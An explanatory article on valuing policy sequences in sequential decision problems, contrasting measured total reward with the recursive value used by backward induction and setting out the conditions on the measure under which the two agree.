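# Measured total reward and the recursive value of a policy sequence

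## What is being valued when a plan covers several decisions?

Measured total reward and recursive value are two ways of valuing a plan that covers several decisions under uncertainty. To find the measured total reward, one adds up the rewards along each possible course of events and then condenses the totals into a single number. To find the recursive value, one condenses the possibilities into a single number at each decision, working back from the last to the first. The two values often agree. When they disagree, they can rank plans differently, so an agent's choice of plan can depend on which value it maximises. Versions of this distinction appear in decision theory, the theory of financial risk and reinforcement learning (the training of agents by reward).

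Both numbers apply to what control theorists call a sequential decision problem, in which someone makes a finite number of decisions one after another and each one affects the situation faced at the next.

### States, controls and rewards

Botta, Jansson and colleagues (2017), in *Sequential decision problems, dependent types and generic solutions*, describe the process behind a sequential decision problem. The decision maker starts in a state, which represents all the information available at that moment. In a model of an international climate agreement, the state might consist of an estimate of the greenhouse gas concentration, a measure of gross domestic product and the number of years since some reference date. The decision maker selects a control, which is one of the actions available in that state. The system then moves to a new state and the decision maker receives a reward. A transition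 function determines which states can follow from a given state and control, and a reward function assigns a number to each combination of old state, control and new state. The aim is to maximize the sum of the rewards over all the steps. The sum may give later rewards less weight than earlier ones. One can also count costs instead of rewards and minimize their sum.

For example, in a game with five columns, a to e, the player moves one column left, one column right, or straight ahead at each step. The player can't move left from a or right from e. A player who starts in b and moves right arrives in c and earns 3. If the player starts in b and moves right, right, ahead and ahead, the states are b, c, d, d and d, and the rewards add up to 16. The complete record of states and controls is called a trajectory, and 16 is its total reward.

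The modeler chooses what goes into the state. Brede and Botta (2020), in *On the Correctness of Monadic Backward Induction*, give the example of a machine that has to perform four operations, A, B, C and D, once each, with B only after A and D only after C. The cost of setting the machine up for an operation may depend on the operation before it. The state is the sequence of operations already performed, and the available controls depend on that sequence. At the start, only A and C are possible.

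A state can also be a dead end. If column e is the only one that exists at step 3 of the column game, a player who starts in column a cannot get there in time and has to stop after two moves. Brede and Botta rule this out by requiring that every state has at least one control and that every control leads to at least one next state.

### Why a list of actions is not enough

In the column game nothing is uncertain, so the starting column and a list of moves determine the whole trajectory, and solving the problem means finding the best list. A fixed list no longer works once a control can have more than one outcome, because the best control at the second step depends on which state the first step produced. Sometimes the listed control is not even available in that state. *Contributions to a computational theory of policy advice and avoidability* (Botta, Jansson and Ionescu, 2017) gives the example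 of a driver who is likely to cause an accident by deciding in advance to turn left, turn right, wait ten seconds at the traffic light and turn right again.

The decision maker needs a rule for each step. A policy is a function that assigns a control to every state that could occur at a given step, and a policy sequence is a list of policies, one for each step. With two states and the same two controls in each, there are eight possible lists of controls for three steps, but four policies for each step and therefore 64 policy sequences. The 64 include the eight lists, as sequences whose policies ignore the state, so the best policy sequence is at least as good as the best list.

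If all the states that might obtain after a step are treated as a single, larger state, that state evolves deterministically, but the decision maker still has to choose policies. Carrying the collection forward by one step requires fixing a control for each state in it, which amounts to choosing a policy. As Botta and colleagues point out in the same paper on policy advice, the policies of the original problem become the controls of the new one.

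A policy sequence can be the best one available and still turn out badly. Botta, Jansson and Ionescu (2018), in *The impact of uncertainty on optimal emission policies*, imagine a driver who follows a routing system's advice to leave the highway to avoid a traffic jam, and has an accident on the other road. The driver will regret the decision, but it was the best one at the time. So the value of a policy sequence has to be a number that one can work out in advance from all the trajectories it might produce, rather than the reward it happens to earn.

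### A toy climate problem

Brede and Botta use a problem small enough to calculate by hand. The world is either Good or Bad, and at each step a decision maker chooses Low or High greenhouse gas emissions. Low emissions keep a Good world Good, while High emissions may turn it Bad. High emissions keep a Bad world Bad, while Low emissions may allow it to recover. The reward depends on the emissions chosen and the state the world reaches.

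| State now | Control | Possible next states, with the reward for each |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Low | Good (3) |
| Good | High | Good (2) or Bad (0) |
| Bad | Low | Good (3) or Bad (1) |
| Bad | High | Bad (0) |

The reward has to depend on the next state because the present state and the control do not determine which state comes next. For example, high emissions in a Good world give a reward of 2 if the world stays Good and 0 if it does not.

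The problem is a simplified version of the one in the 2018 paper on emission policies, where a state has four components: cumulative emissions, the current emission level, the availability of effective technology for reducing emissions, and whether the world is good or bad. There, the bad state is permanent. The simplified version allows recovery and leaves out the probabilities.

Nobody needs an algorithm to solve it. Low is the better control in both states at every step, because it brings the larger rewards and never makes a Bad outcome more likely. Over *n* steps, a decision maker who always selects Low collects 3*n* from a Good start. From a Bad start the total is at least *n*, in the case where the world never recovers. The problem earns its place as a test bed for valuing policy sequences, including poor ones. Take the policy sequence that selects High at the first step and Low at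 the second, whatever the state, and start in Good. Three trajectories are possible:

- The world stays Good under High and then stays Good under Low, for a total reward of 2 + 3 = 5.
- The world tips into Bad under High and recovers under Low, for a total reward of 0 + 3 = 3.
- The world tips into Bad under High and stays there under Low, for a total reward of 0 + 1 = 1.

### Kinds of uncertainty

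In the column game, each control leads to exactly one next state, so there is no uncertainty. In the toy climate problem, the decision maker knows which states may follow but not how likely they are, and the transition function returns a list of next states. Control theorists call such a problem non-deterministic. In a stochastic problem, the transition function returns a probability distribution over next states. For instance, *Responsibility Under Uncertainty* (Botta, Brede and colleagues, 2023) studies a model in which a decision to start a "green" transition has a 10% chance of not being carried out.

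The same operations are available in all of these cases, although the cases look different. These operations are enough to follow a system over many steps, so we don't need a separate theory for each case.

One operation applies a function to every possible outcome. High emissions in a Good world give the list [Good, Bad], and applying the reward function to each entry gives the possible rewards, [2, 0]. If the world had a 90% chance of staying Good, the same operation would turn the distribution over states into a distribution over rewards, in which the reward is 2 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1.

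Another operation puts a known outcome in the same form as an uncertain one. For lists, it makes a list with a single entry, such as [Good], and for probabilities, it gives the outcome probability 1. This lets the same calculation include steps with known results and steps with uncertain ones.

The remaining operation merges two layers of uncertainty into one. Suppose we choose High emissions in a Good world and then Low. After the first step, the possible states are [Good, Bad]. Low emissions turn the Good entry into [Good] and the Bad entry into [Good, Bad], which gives a list of lists, [[Good], [Good, Bad]]. Joining the inner lists gives [Good, Good, Bad], with one entry for each of the three trajectories above. With probabilities, merging means multiplying along each branch and adding up the branches that end in the same state. If both outcomes are equally likely at each uncertain step,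 the world ends up Good with probability ½ + ½ × ½ = ¾ and Bad with probability ¼. The merged list has a different proportion, two Goods to one Bad, because it doesn't record how likely each branch is.

Mathematicians and programmers call a structure with these operations a monad if the operations satisfy a few simple equations. For example, if you treat an uncertain outcome as though it were certain and then merge the two layers, you must get back what you started with. Fuzzy sets, which describe outcomes by vague qualities such as "a big increase in temperature", also form a monad, as does plain certainty, for which all the operations do nothing. A definition or proof written for monads in general therefore covers all these cases.

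### What a measure does

To compare two controls or two policy sequences, a decision maker has to reduce each list or distribution of possible rewards to one number. The function that does this is called a measure (the term is unrelated to measure theory). A decision maker who judges a control by its worst outcome uses the minimum, and one who looks only at the best outcome uses the maximum. The average weights every entry in a list equally, while the expected value weights each outcome by its probability. Most textbooks on the subject use the expected value without discussion.

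The choice of measure can reverse a decision. Suppose one control brings a reward of 4 for certain, while another brings 10 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. The uncertain control is worse if measured by its minimum reward (0) or its expected reward (3), but better if measured by its maximum (10) or the unweighted average of its two possible rewards (5).

The states, controls and transitions do not determine which measure is right. In their work on policy advice, Botta and colleagues treat the measure as the decision maker's own way of valuing uncertainty, and they hold scientific advisers responsible for explaining the consequences of each choice of measure. *Optimization under uncertainty* (2025), a later contribution to the same line of work, helps to distinguish two difficulties. A government may be unsure how to trade short-term costs against climate damage, and it may also be unsure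 what a given policy will bring about. According to the paper, the second kind of uncertainty is the one that requires a measure.

The measure must still be monotonic, which means that it must not go down when some outcomes get better, none gets worse and the probabilities stay the same. The minimum, the maximum, the average and the expected value are all monotonic. Cezar Ionescu showed in a 2009 doctoral thesis that a measure that picks out the most probable reward is not. For example, if the reward is 10 with probability 0.4, 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.3, the measure gives 10. If the 0 is raised to 1, the prospect improves, but a reward of 1 now has probability 0.6, so the measure drops to 1.

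### Where the question came from

A single decision offers only one place to apply the measure, but a policy sequence can be measured either once, at the end, or at every step. The question of whether this choice matters arose from work on climate policy. Botta, Jansson and Ionescu had built a general framework for sequential decision problems under any monad and any monotone measure. They wrote it in Idris, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs, because nobody can test a climate policy by trying it out many times. In a 2018 study, Botta and colleagues used the framework to compare sources of uncertainty. They found that doubts about whether emission decisions would be implemented affected the best policies more than doubts about future technology or critical emission thresholds.

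The framework's algorithm is backward induction, which chooses the last policy first and works back to the start. The framework came with a machine-checked proof that no other policy sequence has a higher value than the one this algorithm finds, where value is defined by the framework's own function, which applies the measure at every step. Textbooks on stochastic problems instead aim to maximise the expected total reward, and they treat the step-by-step calculation as a way to compute it that must be proved correct. For measures other than the expected value, there was no proof that the step-by-step calculation gives the measured total reward.

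In 2019, Brede and Botta gave an introduction to verified decision making at the Université catholique de Louvain, where Marina Martínez Montero asked whether the value function was equivalent to measuring the total rewards. They credit her question with motivating their paper, which found that the answer depends on the measure. Martínez Montero later co-authored the 2023 study of responsibility, in which Botta and colleagues state the equivalence only "for sound choices of" the measure.

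## How can one plan receive two different values?

Valuing a policy sequence involves adding the rewards along a trajectory and measuring alternative outcomes. Measuring condenses those outcomes into one value. The two operations are done in a different order for each of the plan's two values.

### The two definitions

To find the measured total reward of a policy sequence *ps* from a state *x*, list every trajectory that *ps* can produce from *x*, add up the rewards along each one, and apply the measure to the totals. Brede and Botta call this function val′:

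val′(*ps*, *x*) = meas(the total reward of every trajectory that *ps* can produce from *x*)

If the problem has probabilities, each total is paired with the probability of its trajectory. If it has only lists of possibilities, a total shared by two trajectories appears twice.

The definition of the recursive value, val, has two parts. An empty policy sequence, which leaves no decisions to make, has a fixed reference value, normally 0. For a longer sequence, let *p* be the first policy, *ps* the remaining policies and *y* the control that *p* selects in state *x*. Then

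val(*p* followed by *ps*, *x*) = meas(reward(*x*, *y*, *x′*) + val(*ps*, *x′*), for every possible next state *x′*)

For each possible next state, the recursive definition adds the immediate reward to the recursive value of the remaining policies from that state, then measures the results. Each step of the recursion has one policy fewer, so it always reaches the empty sequence. Calculations by hand usually start there and work backwards.

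The reference value is part of the measured total reward too, as the last term of every trajectory's total. Brede and Botta use the same number for every final state. Shimkin (2011), in *Dynamic Programming*, instead starts the backward calculation from a terminal reward that can depend on the final state. A modeler could use such a terminal reward to give extra reward to a plan that leaves the world Good.

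If nothing is uncertain, the order makes no difference, because there is only one trajectory and the measure has nothing to condense. In the column game, the first move brings 3 and the other three together bring 13, so the total is 16 whether one adds all four rewards at once or adds the first to the value of the rest. In *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derive the step-by-step equation for this case by defining the value of a state as the result of generating the whole list of rewards and then adding it up, and showing that the two stages can be fused into a single recursion. This also works when later rewards are discounted by a factor γ, because the discounted sum of a list is its first reward plus γ times the discounted sum of the rest.

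Risk researchers call the two approaches static and nested. In *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chávez and Li, 2026), static risk measures apply to the total cost, and nested ones apply at every stage. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) mentions that nested measures keep a recursion over states but make the criterion harder to interpret. The minimum of the totals is the worst total that can happen, whereas an average of averages of averages has no such plain description.

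### The climate problem calculated both ways

Brede and Botta's worked example uses the toy climate problem with three decision steps. The policies select High, then Low, then High, whatever the state, and the world starts out Good. Five trajectories are possible:

| World after each step | Rewards | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Good, Good, Good | 2 + 3 + 2 | 7 |
| Good, Good, Bad | 2 + 3 + 0 | 5 |
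| Bad, Good, Good | 0 + 3 + 2 | 5 |
| Bad, Good, Bad | 0 + 3 + 0 | 3 |
| Bad, Bad, Bad | 0 + 1 + 0 | 1 |

The measured total reward is therefore meas(7, 5, 5, 3, 1).

The recursive calculation begins with the last policy, High. High emissions in a Good world bring 2 or 0, and in a Bad world they bring 0. With a reference value of 0, the values with one step left are:

- from Good: meas(2, 0)
- from Bad: meas(0)

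The policy before it is Low. A Good world stays Good and the reward is 3. A Bad world either recovers, with a reward of 3, or stays Bad, with a reward of 1. In each case we add the value of the last step from the state reached, so the values with two steps left are:

- from Good: meas(3 + meas(2, 0))
- from Bad: meas(3 + meas(2, 0), 1 + meas(0))

The first policy is High, and the world is Good. It stays Good with a reward of 2 or turns Bad with a reward of 0. The recursive value of the whole sequence is

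meas(2 + meas(3 + meas(2, 0)), 0 + meas(3 + meas(2, 0), 1 + meas(0)))

We have to choose a measure to get a number from this expression. With the unweighted average, the last step is worth 1 from Good and 0 from Bad. The last two steps are worth 3 + 1 = 4 from Good. From Bad, they are worth the average of 3 + 1 and 1 + 0, which is 2.5. The whole sequence is worth the average of 2 + 4 and 0 + 2.5, which is 4.25. But the average of the five totals is 21 ÷ 5 = 4.2.

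The same steps with other measures give these results:

| Measure | Last step, from Good / Bad | Last two steps, from Good / Bad | Recursive value | Measured total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0 / 0 | 3 / 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum | 2 / 0 | 5 / 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Sum | 2 / 0 | 5 / 6 | 13 | 21 |
| Average | 1 / 0 | 4 / 2.5 | 4.25 | 4.2 |

A plan's measured total reward equals its recursive value when the measure is the minimum or the maximum, but the two can differ when the measure is the sum, which Brede and Botta use as their counterexample. The sum is monotonic, so it met the original framework's requirement for measures, although few decision makers would value an uncertain prospect by adding up its alternatives. Monotonicity alone therefore does not guarantee that the two values are equal.

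The gap of 8 between 13 and 21 arises because the totals count some rewards twice. The recursive calculation counts the 2 from the first step once, but two totals, 7 and 5, include it. The 3 from the second step occurs on two branches, one where the world stayed Good and one where it turned Bad and recovered. On each branch, the recursive calculation counts the 3 once, but two totals include it. The totals therefore count an extra 2 and two extra 3s, which add up to 8.

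With the average, the two calculations weight the trajectories differently. Averaging the totals gives each of the five trajectories a weight of one fifth. Averaging at every step divides the weight equally at each fork, so a trajectory that passes through more forks gets less weight. The trajectories worth 7 and 5 that start by staying Good have a weight of one quarter each. The trajectories worth 5 and 3 that pass through Bad and recover have one eighth each, and the one that stays Bad has one quarter. With these weights, the average is 4.25.

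The recursive calculation also discards information. At the first step, only the number 2.5 remains of the Bad branch. The number would be the same if the branch led to 2.5 for certain, or to 5 and 0. The measured total reward keeps every total until the final measurement, which can take all of them into account. For some measures, the lost information does not affect the result, and Brede and Botta's conditions for agreement identify a class of such measures.

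### When the gap reverses a choice

The two values can also rank plans differently. In a constructed example, a decision maker makes a single choice between a safe control and a risky one. The safe control brings a total reward of 1.75 for certain. The risky control brings no immediate reward and leads to one of two states. The first state has one possible continuation, with a reward of 0, and the second has two, each with a reward of 3. The measure is again the unweighted average.

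The risky control has three trajectories, with totals of 0, 3 and 3, so its measured total reward is their average, 2. To get the recursive value, we first average within each state, which gives 0 and 3, and then average those two numbers to get 1.5. The safe control is worth 1.75 by both measures. An agent that maximises measured total reward will therefore choose the risky control, while an agent that maximises the recursive value will choose the safe one.

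Both agents' arithmetic is correct, but their calculations use different probabilities because the list of possibilities doesn't specify any. The expected total reward is 1.5 if the two states after the risky control are equally likely, and 2 if the three trajectories are equally likely.

Small changes to the model can make the two values equal. If the risky control leads straight to three states, worth 0, 3 and 3, the totals are the same as before, so the measured total reward is still 2, but the recursive value rises from 1.5 to 2. If the modeler instead treats the two outcomes worth 3 in the original version as a single outcome, the recursive value stays at 1.5 and the measured total reward falls to 1.5. Two plans with the same collection of totals (and the same probabilities, if there are any) always have the same measured total reward, but their recursive values may differ because these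 also depend on how the trajectories branch.

A similar problem can arise with the expected value if the rewards along a trajectory are combined by something other than addition. In drug discovery, for example, one may care only about the best compound found, and therefore about the largest reward rather than the sum. According to Tang and colleagues, an early method by Quah and Quek (2006) was meant to maximise the expected largest reward, but it wrongly swapped the expectation and the maximum. Suppose that the first reward is 4 for certain and the second is 10 or 0 with equal probability. The largest reward is then 10 or 4, and its expected value is 7. If we swap the two operations, we take the expected value of each reward first, which gives 4 and 5, and then the larger of these, which is 5. The swapped calculation would therefore rank a sure reward of 6 above this gamble, although the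 gamble's expected largest reward is higher.

### What each calculation costs

The measured total reward needs only one measurement, however long the policy sequence is, but the collection of totals can become very large. For example, a policy might select High in a Good world and Low in a Bad one. Both choices leave two possible next states, so the number of trajectories doubles at every step, reaching 8 after three steps and more than a billion after 30. Mansour (1999), in *Return Estimation of a Given Policy*, calls it inefficient to create all possible histories and take a weighted sum of their returns, and recommends starting from the last step instead.

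The recursive value needs many small measurements. With two states and 30 steps, there are at most 60, and each reduces two numbers to one. According to the lecture notes *Markov Decision Processes*, the general running time for the expected value is proportional to the number of steps, the number of controls and the square of the number of states, so doubling the number of steps doubles the running time.

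The notes use the example of a room that is either orderly or messy. The policy is to tidy the room only when it is messy. An orderly day brings a reward of 1 and a messy day brings 0. An orderly room stays orderly the next day with probability 0.7, and a messy room is always orderly the next day. With one day left, the policy is worth 1 from an orderly room and 0 from a messy one. With two days left, it is worth 1 + 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 1.7 from an orderly room and 0 + 1 = 1 from a messy one. With three days left, it is worth 1 + 0.7 × 1.7 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.49 from an orderly room.

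We can check this against the trajectories. The room stays orderly on all three days with probability 0.49, for a total of 3. Otherwise there is exactly one messy day, and the total is 2. The expected total reward is 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2, which is also 2.49. A full week has 21 trajectories, but the backward calculation needs at most 14 values, one for each state on each day.

This saving comes from storing results and reusing them. In the climate calculation, meas(2, 0) occurs twice, because the world can be Good before the last step either by staying Good or by recovering. If we calculate it once and keep the result, we need five measurements instead of six. A program that follows the recursive definition without storing results gains very little. For the policy that forks at every step, it would perform 1 + 2 + 4 + … measurements, which over 30 steps is again more than a billion.

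Storing results helps only if different trajectories pass through the same states. In the machine-scheduling problem, the state is the sequence of operations already performed, so different histories never lead to the same state and stored results are never reused. How much information the modeler includes in the state therefore also affects the amount of computation required.

The advantage is even larger when the goal is to find the best policy sequence. Shimkin compares a search through every policy sequence with a backward calculation that selects the best control for each state at each step. The backward calculation takes only six choices between two controls to find the best of the 64 three-step policy sequences counted earlier. With 20 steps, it takes 40 choices to find the best of about a trillion sequences.

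These shortcuts compute and maximise the recursive value, so a decision maker who cares about the measured total reward can rely on them only if the two values agree. Chávez and Li describe the lack of step-by-step equations as a central challenge for static risk measures, apart from certain special cases. In many practical problems, even backward induction takes too long, and people can only compare a few candidate policies. Brede and Botta point out that their result is useful there too, because it identifies conditions under which one can safely evaluate each candidate with the faster function.

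## When does backward induction maximise the measured total reward?

Backward induction finds a policy sequence with the highest recursive value if addition and the measure are monotonic. The measure determines whether that sequence also has the highest measured total reward. In the earlier example with a safe and a risky control, backward induction with the unweighted average selects the safe one, although the risky one has the higher measured total reward. Brede and Botta found three conditions on the measure that rule out such cases.

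### How the algorithm builds a plan

Backward induction works back from the last step, like the calculation of the recursive value, but it also chooses the policies. At each step, it selects the control in every state that maximises the immediate reward plus the value of the policies already chosen for later steps.

In the toy climate problem with the minimum as the measure, Low is worth 3 from Good and 1 from Bad at the last step, while High is worth 0 from either state. The last policy therefore selects Low in both states. One step earlier, Low is worth 3 + 3 = 6 from Good, while High is worth the smaller of 2 + 3 and 0 + 1, which is 1. From Bad, Low is worth the smaller of 3 + 3 and 1 + 1, which is 2, and High is worth 0 + 1 = 1. The algorithm therefore selects Low in both states again, without ever comparing two whole policy sequences.

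The justification for this shortcut goes back to Richard Bellman, who introduced the method in 1957. Feys, Hansen and Moss (2018), in *Long-Term Values in Markov Decision Processes, (Co)Algebraically*, quote his principle of optimality: whatever the first decision is, the remaining decisions of an optimal policy must be optimal from the state that results. Bellman reasons from an optimal plan to its parts, but backward induction relies on reasoning from the parts to the whole. Brede and Botta state the principle in this second form: if a policy sequence is optimal, putting the best possible policy in front of it gives a longer sequence that is also optimal.

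The difference matters because Bellman's wording, taken literally, is not always true. *An Informal Look at the Principle of Optimality* gives a counterexample in which the plan includes a foolish action at the second step, in a state that has probability zero. This action does not lower the expected reward, so the plan can still be optimal.

The minimum is another case. Suppose the first step leads either to a state that is worth 1 whatever the decision maker does, or to a state that offers a choice between 5 and 10. The worst outcome is 1 either way, so a plan that takes the 5 is optimal, although its second part is not. Backward induction takes the 10, and that plan is also optimal.

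### Why the result has the highest recursive value

The proof requires a total preorder on values, written ≤. This means that every value is ≤ itself, that *a* ≤ *b* and *b* ≤ *c* imply *a* ≤ *c*, and that any two values are comparable. Addition and the measure must also be monotonic, meaning that neither gives a lower result when its inputs rise.

Call a policy sequence optimal if no other sequence of the same length has a higher recursive value from any state. Let *ps* be an optimal policy sequence, and let *p* be the best policy to put in front of it. Now take any rival, made up of a first policy *p′* and remaining policies *ps′*. For every starting state *x*,

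val(*p′* followed by *ps′*, *x*) ≤ val(*p′* followed by *ps*, *x*) ≤ val(*p* followed by *ps*, *x*)

The left-hand inequality holds because *ps* is optimal, so from every state that *p′* can lead to, *ps* is worth at least as much as *ps′*. Adding the same immediate reward to both values and then measuring the results preserves this order, because addition and the measure are both monotonic. The right-hand inequality holds because *p* is the best policy to put in front of *ps*. Together, the inequalities show that *p′* followed by *ps′* is no better than *p* followed by *ps*.

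There is only one empty policy sequence, so it is optimal. Each round of backward induction puts a best policy in front of an optimal sequence, so the result is optimal at every length. The two inequalities do not require any two values to be comparable, but the algorithm needs to compare values when it picks the best control. If each state has finitely many controls, the algorithm can find the best one by trying them all.

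Results of this kind are much older than Brede and Botta's paper. *Composition Principles for Synthesis of Optimal Multistage Processes* (Mitten, 1964) gave simple sufficient conditions for building an optimal process efficiently from optimal subprocesses. *Elements of sequential decision processes* (Denardo, 1966) proved that if increasing the return from future states cannot decrease present returns, then a single policy is optimal for all states.

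A decade later, Iwamoto observed in *The Second Principle of Optimality* that researchers had assumed, sometimes without saying so, that the reward function was monotone and recursive. A function is recursive if the value of the whole can be calculated step by step. The recursive value has this property by definition, but the measured total reward has it only for some measures. Total rewards do not appear in the proof above, which also works for the sum and the average, for which the two values differ.

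### Three conditions on the measure

Brede and Botta's three conditions each concern one operation: treating a known outcome as an uncertain one, merging two layers of uncertainty, and adding a reward.

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | The measure of a certain outcome is that outcome. | meas(certain *v*) = *v* |
| Nesting | Merging two layers and measuring once gives the same number as measuring each inner layer and then measuring the results. | meas(merge *M*) = meas(meas(*m*), for every *m* in *M*) |
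| Addition | Adding a fixed reward to every outcome before measuring gives the same number as adding it afterwards. | meas(*v* + *w*, for every *w* in *m*) = *v* + meas(*m*) |

The minimum satisfies all three conditions. The minimum of the list [5] is 5. For the nested list [[1], [2, 3]], merging gives [1, 2, 3], whose minimum is 1, and measuring in two stages gives the smaller of 1 and 2, which is also 1. Adding 4 to both entries of [2, 3] gives [6, 7], whose minimum is 6, which is 4 plus the original minimum of 2. The maximum also satisfies all three, as the same kind of check shows.

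The conditions generalise a property of the expected value. Adding 4 to every outcome raises the expected value by exactly 4, because the probabilities that weight the outcomes add up to 1. By contrast, adding 4 to each of three entries raises their sum by 12, because each entry has a weight of 1.

The addition condition applies only to non-empty collections of outcomes. For example, Brede and Botta's maximum assigns 0 to an empty list. Adding 4 to every entry leaves the list empty, so its measure stays at 0 instead of rising to 4. This exception doesn't matter in a decision problem where every control leads to at least one next state, because the list of trajectories is then never empty.

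### Why the conditions make the two values equal

The proof is by induction on the length of the policy sequence. We first show that the two values agree for the empty sequence. We then show that they agree for any sequence if they agree for the same sequence without its first policy.

With no decisions left, the only trajectory is the present state alone. Its total is the reference value, normally 0. The measured total reward is therefore meas(certain 0), which equals 0 by the certainty condition. The recursive value of the empty sequence is also 0, by definition.

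For a longer sequence, let *p* be the first policy and *ps* the rest. Let *r*(*x′*) be the immediate reward if the next state is *x′*, and let *T* be a total reward that *ps* can produce from *x′*. Each line of the table equals the line above it, for the reason given.

| Expression | Reason |
|---|---|
| val′(*p* followed by *ps*, *x*) | |
| meas(*r*(*x′*) + *T*, for every *x′* and every *T* from *x′*) | definition of val′ |
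| meas(meas(*r*(*x′*) + *T*, for every *T* from *x′*), for every *x′*) | nesting condition |
| meas(*r*(*x′*) + meas(*T*, for every *T* from *x′*), for every *x′*) | addition condition |
| meas(*r*(*x′*) + val′(*ps*, *x′*), for every *x′*) | definition of val′ |
| meas(*r*(*x′*) + val(*ps*, *x′*), for every *x′*) | the values agree for *ps* |
| val(*p* followed by *ps*, *x*) | definition of val |

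For example, the plan that selects High and then Low from a Good start has totals of 5, 3 and 1. The nesting condition lets us group these by the state that the first step reaches, which turns meas(5, 3, 1) into meas(meas(5), meas(3, 1)). The first step contributes 2 to the total of 5 and 0 to the other two totals. The addition condition lets us take these first rewards out of the inner measurements, which gives the recursive calculation, meas(2 + meas(3), 0 + meas(3, 1)).

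If the measure satisfies the three conditions, and both the measure and addition are monotonic, every policy sequence's measured total reward equals its recursive value. Backward induction then finds a sequence with the highest recursive value, so it also maximises the measured total reward.

Brede and Botta wrote the proof in Idris, and the computer checked every step. The proof needs the monad equations, unlike the earlier proof about the recursive value. They also had to assume explicitly that if two functions give the same result for every input, applying either one to all the outcomes in a collection also gives the same result. Proofs on paper usually take this for granted. They thank an anonymous reviewer for suggesting a more direct proof and weaker conditions.

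A more recent theorem, in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (Rosas, Hyland and Polani, 2026), covers a wider range of problems. The paper separates three requirements for a step-by-step equation: the state must contain enough information to predict what follows, rewards must combine step by step, and the measure must fit both. For the measure, it assumes the nesting condition and a looser version of the addition condition that lets a reward and a measured value combine by a different operation from the one that combines two rewards. It also assumes monotonicity to get from the value of a given policy to the best one.

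Rosas and colleagues do not list a certainty condition. Their trajectories never end, so their proof does not have to cover an empty policy sequence. If the values are ordinary numbers and the measure does satisfy the certainty condition, their looser addition condition is no more general, because applying it to a single certain outcome shows that the two operations must be the same.

### Measures that fail

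The three counterexamples in Brede and Botta's paper all use lists of possibilities and ordinary addition, and all three measures are monotonic.

The average fails the nesting condition. Merging [[1], [2, 3]] gives [1, 2, 3], whose average is 2. If we first average the inner lists, we get 1 and 2.5, whose average is 1.75. The other two conditions hold, since the average of a single number is that number, and adding 4 to every entry raises the average by 4. Brede and Botta consider this case important because the average looks like a harmless way to treat outcomes as equally likely without writing down probabilities. They considered redefining the merging of lists so that it averages each inner list, but this makes sense only for lists of numbers and works only with a restricted class of functions.

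The sum fails the addition condition. For example, adding 4 to both entries of [2, 3] gives [6, 7], whose sum is 13, while 4 plus the sum of the original list is 9. As a result, backward induction can choose a control that does not maximise the measured total reward. Suppose one control leads to a total of 4 for certain. Another brings 3 at the first step and leads to a state with two possible continuations, each worth 0. The second control has two trajectories, each with a total of 3, so its measured total reward is 6, but its recursive value is 3. Backward induction therefore picks the first control.

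Brede and Botta violate the certainty condition with a measure that takes the maximum and adds 1, so [5] has the value 6. They say that each of their three measures fails exactly one condition, and conclude that the conditions are independent of one another. But this measure also fails the nesting condition. Merging 0 gives [0], which has the value 1, whereas measuring 0 in two stages gives 1 and then 2.

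With ordinary addition, the nesting and addition conditions imply the certainty condition, so no example using ordinary addition could have worked. Let *c* be the measure of a certain 0. By the addition condition, the measure of any certain *v* is *v* + *c*, so the measure of a certain *c* is *c* + *c*. By the nesting condition applied to 0, the measure of a certain *c* is also *c*. Therefore *c* = *c* + *c*, so *c* is 0 and the measure of a certain *v* is *v*.

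The conditions are independent if rewards can combine in other ways. For example, suppose only the largest reward along a trajectory counts, and the measure is the larger of 1 and the largest entry in the list. The nesting and addition conditions hold, with "the larger of" in place of "plus", but the certainty condition fails because a reward that is certain to be 0 has the value 1.

### A recipe for lists

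Checking the conditions from scratch for every new measure would be tedious. For lists, Brede and Botta give a recipe based on familiar algebra. Choose an operation that combines two values into one, and measure a list by combining all its entries. The operation must be associative, so that it does not matter how we group the entries, and it must have a neutral element, which changes nothing when combined with another value. Mathematicians call such a structure a monoid. If adding a reward also distributes over the operation, in the sense that

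*v* + (*a* combined with *b*) = (*v* + *a*) combined with (*v* + *b*)

then all three conditions hold. If the operation is monotonic, so is the measure.

The neutral element gives the certainty condition, since combining a single entry with it leaves the entry unchanged. The nesting condition follows mainly from associativity, because merging lists only removes the grouping. Distributivity gives the addition condition. The average of two numbers cannot be the operation because it is not associative. Averaging 1 with 2 and the result with 3 gives 2.25, but averaging 1 with the average of 2 and 3 gives 1.75.

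The following table tests distributivity with a reward of 4 and outcomes of 2 and 3.

| Measure | How rewards combine | Reward applied after measuring | Reward applied before measuring | Distributes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | addition | 4 + 2 = 6 | smaller of 6 and 7 = 6 | yes |
| Maximum | addition | 4 + 3 = 7 | larger of 6 and 7 = 7 | yes |
| Sum | addition | 4 + 5 = 9 | 6 + 7 = 13 | no |
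| Product | addition | 4 + 6 = 10 | 6 × 7 = 42 | no |
| Sum | multiplication | 4 × 5 = 20 | 8 + 12 = 20 | yes |

The last row shows that whether the conditions hold depends jointly on the measure and on how rewards are combined. With the sum as the measure, they fail when rewards are added along a trajectory and hold when rewards are multiplied. The second case is familiar from probability, where multiplying the probabilities of a trajectory's steps gives the probability of the trajectory, and summing these products gives the probability that one of several trajectories occurs.

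The recipe also yields less obvious measures. Let *a* combined with *b* be log(exp(*a*) + exp(*b*)), a smooth version of the maximum. Addition distributes over it. For example, adding 4 to both 2 and 3 raises their smooth maximum by 4, from about 3.31 to about 7.31. Discounting breaks this property. Suppose later rewards count half. Two outcomes of 2 have a smooth maximum of about 2.69, which halves to about 1.35, but halving the outcomes first gives a smooth maximum of about 1.69. The ordinary minimum and maximum keep the property, because halving all the outcomes also halves the smallest and the largest.

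A set of values together with a measure that satisfies the certainty and nesting conditions is an Eilenberg–Moore algebra of the monad. The term comes from category theory, the mathematics of structures and the maps between them. The addition condition makes "add *v*" a homomorphism, a map that respects this structure. As Feys and colleagues define it, applying a homomorphism to each element and then condensing gives the same result as condensing first and then applying it.

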